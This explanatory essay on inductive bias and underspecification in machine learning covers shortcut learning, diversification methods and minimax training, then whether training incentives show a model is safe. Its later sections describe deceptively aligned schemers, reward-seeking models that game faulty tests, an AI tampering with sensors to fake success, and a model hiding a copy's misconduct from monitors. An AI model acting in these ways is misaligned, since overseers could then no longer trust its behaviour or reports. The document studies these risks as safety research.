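Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a more complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.2. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 600 bits for the shortcut and 1,200 for the complex rule. With 10,000 examples, they are 5,100 and 3,000 bits. The complex rule becomes the better choice above (1,000 − 100)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 3,000 examples.

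If both rules predict the training labels equally well, the shorter one gives the shorter message at every N, so an ideal compressor would always use the shortcut.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured images of handwritten digits. The networks had to judge whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5, and colour was an easy clue but less reliable than shape. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape, and they switched sooner when colour was less reliable.

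In another version, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. But the watermarks depended on the source of the image, and a network had to learn many separate patterns to use them. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which made them less dependable on images from a new source. The switch took more data when there were more watermark patterns to learn.

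To predict these switches, Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, then added up the networks' extra loss while they were still learning it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The predictions assume that a network uses one feature at a time, but the networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point. Real data may contain many overlapping features that each predict the label only partly, which would make the switches harder to predict.

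### The training mix and the rule of grammar

In the digit experiments, one feature predicted the labels better than the other. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) instead examined two rules that fit a training task equally well. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

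A model can turn a statement into a question using a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules are correct for every question in training. The stress test used statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the hierarchical rule correctly moves "does" and the linear rule moves "doesn't".

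The models also practised copying statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied the grammar of these statements. In some, a clause came between the subject and its verb (centre embedding), as in the stress test. In others, any extra clause came at the end. The researchers trained models from 50 random seeds on each data set, and every model scored 100% on the ordinary test.

Without any copying, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. The result was the same when every copied statement had its extra clause at the end. But when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule.

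Copying a statement does not show how to turn it into a question, so the training questions still fit both rules equally well. Qin and colleagues suggest that predicting the words of a centre-embedded statement requires a model to connect a subject with a distant verb, which is easier if the model represents the sentence as a tree of clauses. In compression terms, a model that has learned this tree structure for copying would need few extra bits to use it for questions.

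They then mixed the two kinds of statement in different proportions. In every mix, runs with stable stress-test accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%. When one kind of statement dominated, most runs learned the rule it favoured. In a more even mix, or even when only 10% of statements favoured the linear rule, runs with different seeds settled on different rules, and some kept switching between the two.

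Runs on the same mix differed only in their random seed, so the seed determined which rule each run learned. The mix changed how likely each rule was.

The variety of the copied statements also mattered. Models trained on fewer than five different centre-embedded sentence structures learned to handle those structures but could not apply the rule to new ones. With five to 20, many runs were unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

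In the unstable runs, behaviour on the stress test kept changing while training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. The result therefore also depended on when training stopped, which makes it hard to describe these runs as a single random draw from the functions that fit.

A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. When only 5% of the sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did no better than chance on the stress test. As the share rose towards 50%, most learned the hierarchical rule. All the sentences came from artificial grammars with a 72-word vocabulary, so these proportions probably would not apply to ordinary text.

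### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that even if neural networks prefer simple solutions, this preference does not explain why the networks succeed on new data. In classical learning theory, a class of models is simple if it is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. Theorems show that a model from such a class that does well on enough training data will probably do about as well on new data from the same source. These theorems do not explain the success of neural networks, which can fit random labels. In newer explanations, an individual solution is simple if, for instance, it has small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking that kind of simplicity to success on new data.

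The simplicity of an individual solution depends on how one describes it. In the earlier example, the smallest weights that fit the input (2, 1) with label 5 were (2, 1). Suppose the second feature is a length in centimetres and someone records it in millimetres instead. The input becomes (2, 10), and the smallest weights that fit are about (0.096, 0.48). For an object with a first feature of 1 and a length of zero, the original model outputs 2 and the new one outputs about 0.096. Each model has the smallest weights that fit in its own units, but the data don't determine which units are right.

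Description length has the same problem, since a rule that is short in one programming language may be long in another. A common reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever one is describing, because either language can run programs written in the other by adding a translator.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, a study of a theory that predicts from the shortest descriptions of the data, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that this fixed amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages chosen. Even a small difference could matter. If each bit halves a function's probability, a seven-bit difference turns even odds into odds of about 100 to 1. Anyone who argues that deceptive models are simpler or more complex than honest ones therefore has to say which language they are using to measure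 simplicity.

Marty and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice of language by using the network itself to measure simplicity. They then claim that networks tend to rely on features that are quick to learn in isolation, which an experiment can test. But this claim does not explain why quickly learned features should be the right ones, and in their experiments the colour shortcut was the wrong one.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they consider too strong an assumption to explain much. Another is to suppose that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. A narrower proposal, from Batterman and Woodward, is that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to learning. If that is right, a bias that works for photographs may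 not work for other data. Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

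## Can training be changed so that it leaves less open?

Inductive bias always selects some solution, but it may not be the one the developer wants. The developer can change the training so that fewer unwanted solutions fit, or train several solutions and choose among them.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) imagine a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would rule out a classifier that relies on the background.

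### Adding examples that separate the solutions

A few examples that separate the intended solution from an alternative can change what a model learns. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough to change what the agents pursued. But someone has to suspect the alternative first, for instance that a model recognizes cows by their backgrounds, before looking for examples such as pictures of cows in deserts.

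The model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which examples to add. In active learning, people label the inputs on which the model is least confident. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows how this can fail, using a small problem with one reliable feature and another that usually agreed with it in training. The classifier made wrong predictions with high confidence over a large region of inputs, so active learning would not have selected those inputs for labelling. Likewise, a model that recognises camels by the sand would mislabel the desert cow with high confidence.

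Disagreement between models can help find examples for people to label. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses a group of models that predict which of two answers people would prefer, and trains language models to write pairs of answers on which the group disagrees. On new prompts, 33.7% of these pairs passed a disagreement threshold that 10% of ordinary pairs passed. But if every model in the group has learned the same shortcut, they will agree, and this method won't find it.

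Pairs of answers that people judge equally good can also help. If the preferred answer in the training data is usually the longer one, a tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length alone doesn't make an answer better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) measured accuracy on comparisons where misleading features carried no information. Accuracy was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 unselected ties, and 80.2% with 100 carefully selected ones. Adding all the available ties lowered accuracy on the original source from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the misleading features did help there. The original failure was, strictly speaking, structural, since the original objective had a single best solution, which was wrong.

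A developer who can't list the misleading features can still vary the data broadly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using examples with many kinds of misleading features. Both models improved on kinds that were absent from the fine-tuning, but got worse on ordinary images.

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of data sets that each draw on several sources, such as different hospitals. Accuracy varied between runs only slightly more on new sources than on familiar ones, with average standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 points, excluding two data sets with small test groups. Teney and colleagues point out an exception, the task of recognising tumours in images of tissue, where accuracy at new hospitals varied greatly between seeds.

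Using varied training sources helps only if the relationship between the misleading feature and the label differs among them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if this relationship is the same in every source, the correct solution can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

### Training models to be different

Another approach is to train several models that fit the data in different ways and then look at where they disagree. The penalty that Teney and colleagues use for this compares the models' input gradients. An input gradient, ∇f(x), lists how much the output would change if each part of the input x changed slightly. For two models, the penalty is

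cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

It is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the two-feature example, a model's input gradient is its pair of weights. Two runs that both end at (0.5, 0.5) get the full penalty, while runs that end at (1, 0) and (0, 1) get none. But (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) also fit the data perfectly, and they get no penalty because they are at right angles, even though each uses both features. So a set of models can avoid the penalty without including the one a developer wants.

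Images make this problem much worse, because each model can satisfy the penalty by relying on a few different pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to learn which changes occur naturally, and penalise sensitivity to any others. Their full loss is

average prediction loss + λ₁ × average of cos² over pairs of models + λ₂ × average of ‖proj(∇f) − ∇f‖²

where proj(∇f) is the part of the gradient that corresponds to natural changes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

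They tested it on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any of the four was enough to predict the label. In each of the four tests, only one picture predicted the label, and guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the best of eight models on each test.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
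|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With both penalties | 97 | 85 | 61 | 62 |
| With both penalties, then fine-tuning | 100 | 91 | 81 | 67 |
| Directly on data like the test | 100 | 92 | 81 | 69 |

Models trained the ordinary way used only the digit, regardless of the seed. The fine-tuning step drops the penalties and trains each model on the parts of the image it already relies on most.

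On the tumour images, the best of 12 models reached 82.5% accuracy at new hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. In both experiments, Teney and colleagues used the correct answers to the test to pick the best model. They could not have picked it from accuracy at familiar hospitals, and the best model usually differed between groups of new hospitals. However, accuracy on a labelled 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, correlated almost perfectly (99.87%) with accuracy on the rest.

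Lee and colleagues compare the models' answers instead of their gradients. Their network has several output layers, called heads, each of which learns to fit the labelled data. The heads also label a set of unlabelled images from the new source, and a penalty makes their answers there as independent as possible. For heads with answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, it is the mutual information:

KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁)p(ŷ₂) )

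Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand equally often. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree on half the photographs, and their penalty is zero. Two heads that both use the animal get a penalty of 0.69. So does a pair in which one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, because both depend on the same feature. A further term discourages heads from giving every image the same label.

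To choose a head, people label the images on which the heads disagree most. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, after removing every training picture in which the background did not match the bird. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst. Their method scored 82.4%, compared with 36.0% when the same procedure was used to choose between two ordinary networks trained separately. Choosing between those networks helped little, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background.

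### How often should the models disagree?

The mutual-information penalty works best when the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled images. If only a tenth of those images have mismatched backgrounds, the correct pair of heads would disagree on just that tenth, but the penalty pushes them to disagree on more.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) that accuracy could drop by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data did not suit the method. A rival method, which pushes models to disagree as often as possible, worked best when the misleading feature always pointed to the wrong label. Choosing the second-best network design or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing the unlabelled data, they could make either of two designs succeed while the other did no better than guessing. They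 saw no meaningful benefit from training more than two models, although two would not be enough for Teney and colleagues' collages.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption about how often the models should disagree, requiring only a minimum rate. If a developer assumes that the features conflict in at least 10% of 1,000 unlabelled images, ACE selects the 50 that the first head is most likely to label 0 and the second 1, and the 50 most likely to get the opposite labels. It trains the heads to disagree confidently on only those 100 images, and repeats the selection as the heads change.

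Across six data sets, ACE did best when the assumed minimum was close to the true rate, and poorly when it was too high. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss jumps, but admit that this rule is somewhat ad hoc.

They also applied ACE to a safety problem. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and sensors report whether the diamond is still there. In the trusted training data, the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" fit the data equally well. But if the system tampers with the sensors, they can report that the diamond is safe when it is not. On two artificial tasks of this kind, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, ACE distinguished real successes from faked ones better than the method of Lee and colleagues. The best method on both tasks looked for inconsistencies between several measurements,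 which ACE does not use. ACE came within 1% of that method on the diamond task. ACE might still work against a system whose tampering never produces such inconsistencies, but the experiments did not test this.

As with the weights (2, −1), ACE's heads may disagree because of features unrelated to the intended distinction. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) points out that training for disagreement also takes a lot of computation. *DIVERSE* avoids retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a finished network and searching for settings that keep its accuracy but change its predictions. This reduces the computation needed to find alternatives, but someone still has to decide which one is right.

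### Retraining and choosing by stress test

A developer who already has a stress test can train the same procedure with many seeds and keep the model that does best on the test. Among McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, this method would have found one that did far better than average on the swapped sentences, but none that could handle passives.

An ordinary test can be a poor substitute for a stress test. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Some gene variants nearly always occur together, and each model used a different selection of variants to represent these clusters. The models were about equally accurate for new British patients but differed much more for patients from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy for the first set of patients was almost unrelated to its accuracy for the second (a rank correlation of 0.135). *Change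 is Hard* (2023) cites a finding that choosing models by average accuracy can lower accuracy on the worst-served group by more than 20 points.

Choosing a model by its score on one stress test does little to improve behaviour that the test doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 100 BERT models on HANS and on 11 other stress tests, which covered things like spelling mistakes, negation and arithmetic. The models' scores on HANS had rank correlations of only about −0.1 to 0.2 with their scores on the other tests.

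Suppose that scores on two tests follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.1. If we select the run that scores best on the first test out of 100, it will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that test, but only about 0.25 above average on the second. It has a 40% chance of being below average on the second test.

Adding more tests helps, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. If a model must meet ten unrelated requirements and half of all runs meet each one, only about one run in 1,000 meets them all. A developer who does 100 runs has a 9% chance of finding one.

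Sometimes a stress test reveals a better remedy than selection. After finding that the kidney-injury models relied on the time of day, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model without that information. In a preliminary test, it did just as well on ordinary patients. When a procedure is underspecified, ruling out a bad solution need not reduce accuracy on ordinary cases, because another solution fits them equally well.

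### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare cases have little effect. One alternative is to minimise the loss under the worst of several plausible changes to the data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that this improved on ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on photographs of celebrities, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits. This method can protect only against changes the developer has allowed for.

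For reinforcement learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax expected regret. Regret is the reward that an agent misses. In a level θ, a policy π has the expected regret

G(π, θ) = V\*(θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the policy's expected reward and V\* is the highest expected reward that any policy could get in that level.

Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching some cheese. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in the other 1%. A mouse that always goes to the corner misses at most 0.01 reward on average. If training can end with any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can end with this one.

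Now let an adversary choose the levels. It will pick only those with the cheese elsewhere. If the mouse never finds the cheese there, its regret is 1. Minimax training looks for the policy with the lowest regret against such an adversary:

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π, Λ) ]

where Λ is any mix of the possible levels. With the same tolerance of 0.02, this objective rejects the corner-seeking mouse.

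Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this example. Let α be the share of levels in training that separate the intended goal from the proxy (here, the corner), and let β be the share after training. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and C is an amount of reward that a policy can lose on each separating level by pursuing the proxy. If α ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance, some policy within ε of the best average reward in training will pursue the proxy perfectly afterwards and miss more than βC of the true reward. The theorem shows that training could return such a policy, but whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

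By the other theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true reward, whatever mix of the possible levels it encounters after training. This holds because a policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of those levels.

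The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce the separating levels and that the reward is correct in them. The adversary must also find the worst mix of levels, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. If the policy cannot observe the whole level, the guarantee must also allow for regret that no single policy could avoid.

### Where current methods miss the optimum

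Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, as in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. The share of separating levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

Ordinary training on random levels produced mice with the wrong goal unless separating levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and chest worlds, or about 1% in the dish world.

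They compared this with two methods that approximate minimax training. One stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The other also edits those levels to create similar ones. In the corner world, both methods taught the intended goal when only 1% of levels were separating. But they generally failed when such levels became rare enough, because the adversary seldom found one to store. When there were none, the editing method could succeed only if its edits created some.

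Another weakness was the estimate of regret, which is the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in a level minus its recent average there. Suppose the highest possible reward in a level is 3, but the agent has never got more than 1 and now averages 1. Its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary does not select the level. Something like this seems to have happened in the chest world. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the separating levels, and the editing method did worse there than ordinary training.

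When the researchers calculated the highest possible reward exactly, agents trained with the editing method learned the intended goal in all three worlds, even with only one separating level in 100,000. That calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues have since developed an estimate that identifies difficult levels better, especially in larger environments (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026). They aimed to improve performance in new levels generally, so a separate test is needed to show whether the estimate also prevents agents from learning the wrong goal.

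### The missing information

All of these remedies add information that the original objective lacked, whether from a label for a desert cow, a stress test, or a list of possible levels with a correct reward in each. Two methods from earlier sections also do this. Yang and Park copied a representation from a better run, and Kutasov and colleagues added the reasons behind good conduct to the training examples.

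In the two-feature example, the missing information is a single number, w₁ − w₂. Training many models can reveal that the original data don't determine this number, but finding the right value requires information from outside those data.

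## Can a model's safety be inferred from its training incentives?

A simple argument for trusting a trained model runs as follows:

1. Training rewards only good conduct.
2. The model earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. Therefore, it will behave well when people use it.

One might argue that a model is safe if its training reward was correct and it earned a lot of that reward. The CoinRun agents met both conditions, but they ignored the coin once it was moved. The argument also needs the premise that either every model in the near-optimal set behaves acceptably in use or the inductive bias of training picks one that does. Neither follows from correct reward and high performance.

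Those premises do support a weaker conclusion. Suppose that good conduct always earns the highest reward available and that each case of misconduct costs at least c. If the model misses an average reward of ε, then

share of cases with misconduct ≤ ε / c

With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.5, the model misbehaves in at most one in 500 cases drawn from the training source. At that rate, a service handling a billion such requests could have two million failures. Misconduct in situations that never arise in training doesn't reduce the reward, so the score doesn't limit how often it happens.

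The first premise is also often false. For example, Jiang and colleagues' models earned their reward by gaming the visible tests. But the argument would still have a gap even if the reward were perfect.

### A model that behaves well for strategic reasons

Adding a few training levels with the coin in a different place was enough to correct the CoinRun agents. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers deceptively aligned models, which more examples might not correct. Such a model behaves well in training so that it can get through training unchanged and pursue some other goal later. To do this, it must understand that it is in training and care about what happens afterwards.

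Hubinger borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some just want to please the child, and some, the schemers, want control of the business for their own purposes. The schemers will try to give the same interview answers as the candidates who want to help.

He assumes that developers have trained the model on such varied and difficult examples that it has to understand exactly what they want. Three kinds of model could then score perfectly:

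- An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what its developers want and do that.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well to protect it.

More training examples can't separate these models if the deceptive one behaves well whenever it thinks it is in training. A real opportunity to do serious harm without being stopped would separate them, but developers can't safely provide one. They can stage a fake one, and Hubinger expects this to expose some early deceptive models. But he thinks more capable models will recognise that it is fake, and that retraining a model after catching it may only make it more cautious.

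All three kinds earn the same reward, so the kind that training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger says researchers understand inductive bias poorly, so he works through two possibilities, high and low path dependence.

### If path dependence is high

If training is highly path-dependent, similar runs can produce very different models. Hubinger's evidence includes McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models and reinforcement-learning setups that succeed on some runs and learn almost nothing on others. Predicting the outcome requires asking which changes to the model would raise its reward fastest at each stage of training.

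He starts with a model that has learned rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right in CoinRun, and is also learning how the world works.

To become internally aligned, a model has to perfect its goal before it understands the training process. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely when the goal is complicated, because most of the early gains in reward come from learning about the world, and each refinement of a fairly good substitute goal adds less reward than the last.

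To become corrigibly aligned, the model has to replace its substitute goals with a reference to what the developers want, and that reference has to be exactly right. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If it sees a person first, learning more about mothers won't change what it follows. Training would have to correct many such errors, one after another.

The deceptive route is shorter. The model keeps its substitute goal but starts to care about it over the long term. If it wants as many coins as possible in the long run and understands training, it can work out that it should do whatever earns reward now. It then uses everything it knows about what the developers want, so its reward rises quickly. After that, its reward no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so the reward doesn't push that goal towards the intended one.

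This route may be harder for training to follow than it looks. Gradient descent makes small changes, and caring slightly more about the future might not raise the reward until the model cares enough to start planning around training. The account also depends on the model having a goal that training can change separately from everything else. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined had no single goal of that kind. Hubinger himself calls the account simplified and expects real models to be messier.

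### If path dependence is low

When path dependence is low, similar training runs reach much the same solution, whatever happens early on. Hubinger cites small networks that seem to learn nothing general about arithmetic for a long time, then settle on an exact algorithm. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues that supports the volume hypothesis. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but noted that low and high path dependence are ends of a continuum. The grammar experiments of Qin and colleagues fall somewhere in between, because how often runs with different random seeds agreed depended on the mix of training data.

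Here Hubinger compares the finished models, treating each as a combination of knowledge about the world, a method of planning, and a goal. All three kinds need roughly the same knowledge and planning, so they differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. An internally aligned model has to contain the full intended goal, which may be complicated. A deceptive one can have any long-term goal, however simple, and work out the rest from its knowledge of the world. A bias towards simplicity would therefore favour deception.

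A bias towards speed would work against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger doubts this will help much. Developers build larger models partly for the extra computation they can do. In one translation experiment, networks only just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

He concludes that training favours deception by default under either possibility, but he doesn't know by how much. He measures the disadvantage of aligned models in bits. If each bit halves their share of outcomes, a disadvantage of 10 bits means that about one run in 1,024 produces an aligned model. A developer who did 1,024 runs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. With a disadvantage of 10,000 bits, retraining would be hopeless. Even with a disadvantage of 10 bits, the developer would need a way to recognise the aligned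 model, because its training score would be no higher than the others'.

### Different motives with the same reward

Deception is only one way for a model with the wrong motives to earn full reward. The behavioral selection model, summarised in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is a way to predict an AI's motives by asking which ones lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The model identifies three main families of motive that could earn close to the maximum:

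| Family | Why it behaves as training rewards | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | They want reward, or something closely tied to being selected | Keep doing whatever they expect to be rewarded |
| Schemers | Being selected gives them influence they can use for a later goal | Behave well until they can pursue that goal |
| Mixtures of narrower drives | Together, the drives produce the rewarded behaviour in every training situation | Depends on which drives a new situation sets off |

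The intended motive is missing from the table because rewards usually have flaws. Suppose that 2% of the problems in a coding course have a faulty test that rejects correct programs. A model that always writes correct programs earns at most 0.98, while one that writes whatever passes the test can earn 1. If the tolerance ε is 0.01, the model the developers wanted isn't in the near-optimal set.

All three families are compatible with the same reward, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Redwood Research gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to stop seeking reward when another plan would serve its long-term goal better. If that situation never comes up in training, this reasoning goes unused and might fade.

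But unused parts of a network don't always fade. In the two-feature example, training never changed w₁ − w₂ because the loss didn't depend on it. A penalty on large weights that shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step would reduce a difference of 0.8 to about 0.29 after 1,000 steps. Whether a schemer's unused reasoning fades may therefore depend on details of training that are unrelated to the reward.

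The fitness-seekers also differ among themselves. Reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and γ is a number from 0 to 1. If the only reward comes at the end of a task and γ is 1, every action's return equals the reward for the whole task. Training then can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for the whole task from one that, at each step, pursues only the return on its current action. Redwood Research suggests that the second model may be safer, because taking power would require many actions to work together.

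Another difference could appear if developers use a model to monitor copies of itself. A model whose goal is to remain in use might hide a copy's misconduct, since a report could lead the developers to withdraw them both, while a model whose goal is reward for its current task has little reason to hide it.

Developers may be able to detect some of these motives. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated system. If the model believes the offer and wants immediate reward, it should set its reward to the maximum. A model that wants to stay in use, or a schemer, should decline. But if the developers then train against the behaviour they detected, they may end up with one of the kinds of model that would decline.

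The behavioral selection model covers only what training reinforces, so it leaves out later changes, such as an AI revising its aims after thinking about them. It also describes the motives that would earn the most reward, but real training often stops short of that maximum.

### Counting possible goals

The best-known argument about which motives training is likely to produce is a counting argument. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote it from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is that non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while schemers can have almost any long-term goal. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

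Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 pairs. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly is

19,999^(99,999,008)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers for most other pairs. If training selected one at random, the network would almost never learn to add, but it does learn to add.

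They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line is drawn from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

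| How one chooses the line | Probability |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

The same thing happens in the earlier network with 27 weight settings. The constant rule has a probability of 80% if we count weight settings, but only 25% if we count the four rules that fit. Neither count gives the probability that gradient descent will find the constant rule.

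Belrose and Pope are right that we can't infer much from the number of possible goals without a measure of how likely training is to find each one. Carlsmith told them that he prefers a looser version of the counting argument, in which there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer and the possibility therefore deserves substantial weight. They object that this relies on the same principle. The looser version is a reasonable way to say that nobody has ruled schemers out, but we can't use it to estimate how likely they are.

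Some commenters on their essay defend a different version that counts descriptions or programs and gives shorter ones more weight. This version doesn't predict that networks will fail at addition, because the correct rule is short. It may still favour schemers, because "any long-term goal" takes less information to specify than one particular goal.

The result depends heavily on the details, though. Suppose a model already has a million concepts, one of which is the intended goal and half of which would work as a schemer's goal. Picking out the intended concept takes about 20 bits, while picking any of the half million takes one. If each bit halves the probability, schemers are favoured by about 500,000 to 1. But training on the intended task might make that concept much easier to pick out. If it took only two bits, schemers would be favoured by only 2 to 1. If a schemer also needed two bits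 for its strategic reasoning, the odds would be 2 to 1 against schemers. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The comparison with addition is also limited, because developers would notice if a network had merely memorised its examples and failed a held-out test, but a schemer would pass that test. The success of neural networks on held-out data is therefore good evidence against memorising but weak evidence against scheming.

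Belrose and Pope also argue that inductive bias works against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. The second point applies less to current models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

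Some researchers doubt that an AI will have a separate inner goal at all. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for operations and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans might just turn up ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, rather than clever schemes to avoid lawsuits. For example, the system might choose a plan to clean the operating room forever and never operate.

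Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument doesn't justify a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't provide evidence against it. The estimate has to rest on their claims about inductive bias, which they present only briefly.

Counting possible AIs is uninformative unless one also knows what training favours. A comment on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with evolution. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time because it favours them.

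### What observers can predict from behaviour

If training incentives don't show whether a model is safe, one could observe its behavior and infer how it will act in other situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much can be inferred this way. They generously assume that the AI always chooses the action it expects to work best, that it has learned the exact effects of its actions in training, and that the observer has unlimited data.

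In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Every patient has one of two levels of blood pressure. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a drug that puts everyone at the same level, which 40% of the training patients already had. Two different beliefs about how the treatments work fit the training data perfectly:

| Situation | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
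|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under either belief | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the drug, under the first belief | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the drug, under the second belief | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who has seen every decision and outcome in training can't tell which belief the AI holds, so they can't predict what it will choose.

The data do narrow the possibilities. Of all the training patients, 20% were at the level the drug produces and responded to treatment A. Another 60% were at the other level, and anywhere from none to all of them might respond to A under the drug. So the AI could believe that A will work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients. By the same reasoning, the range for B is 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

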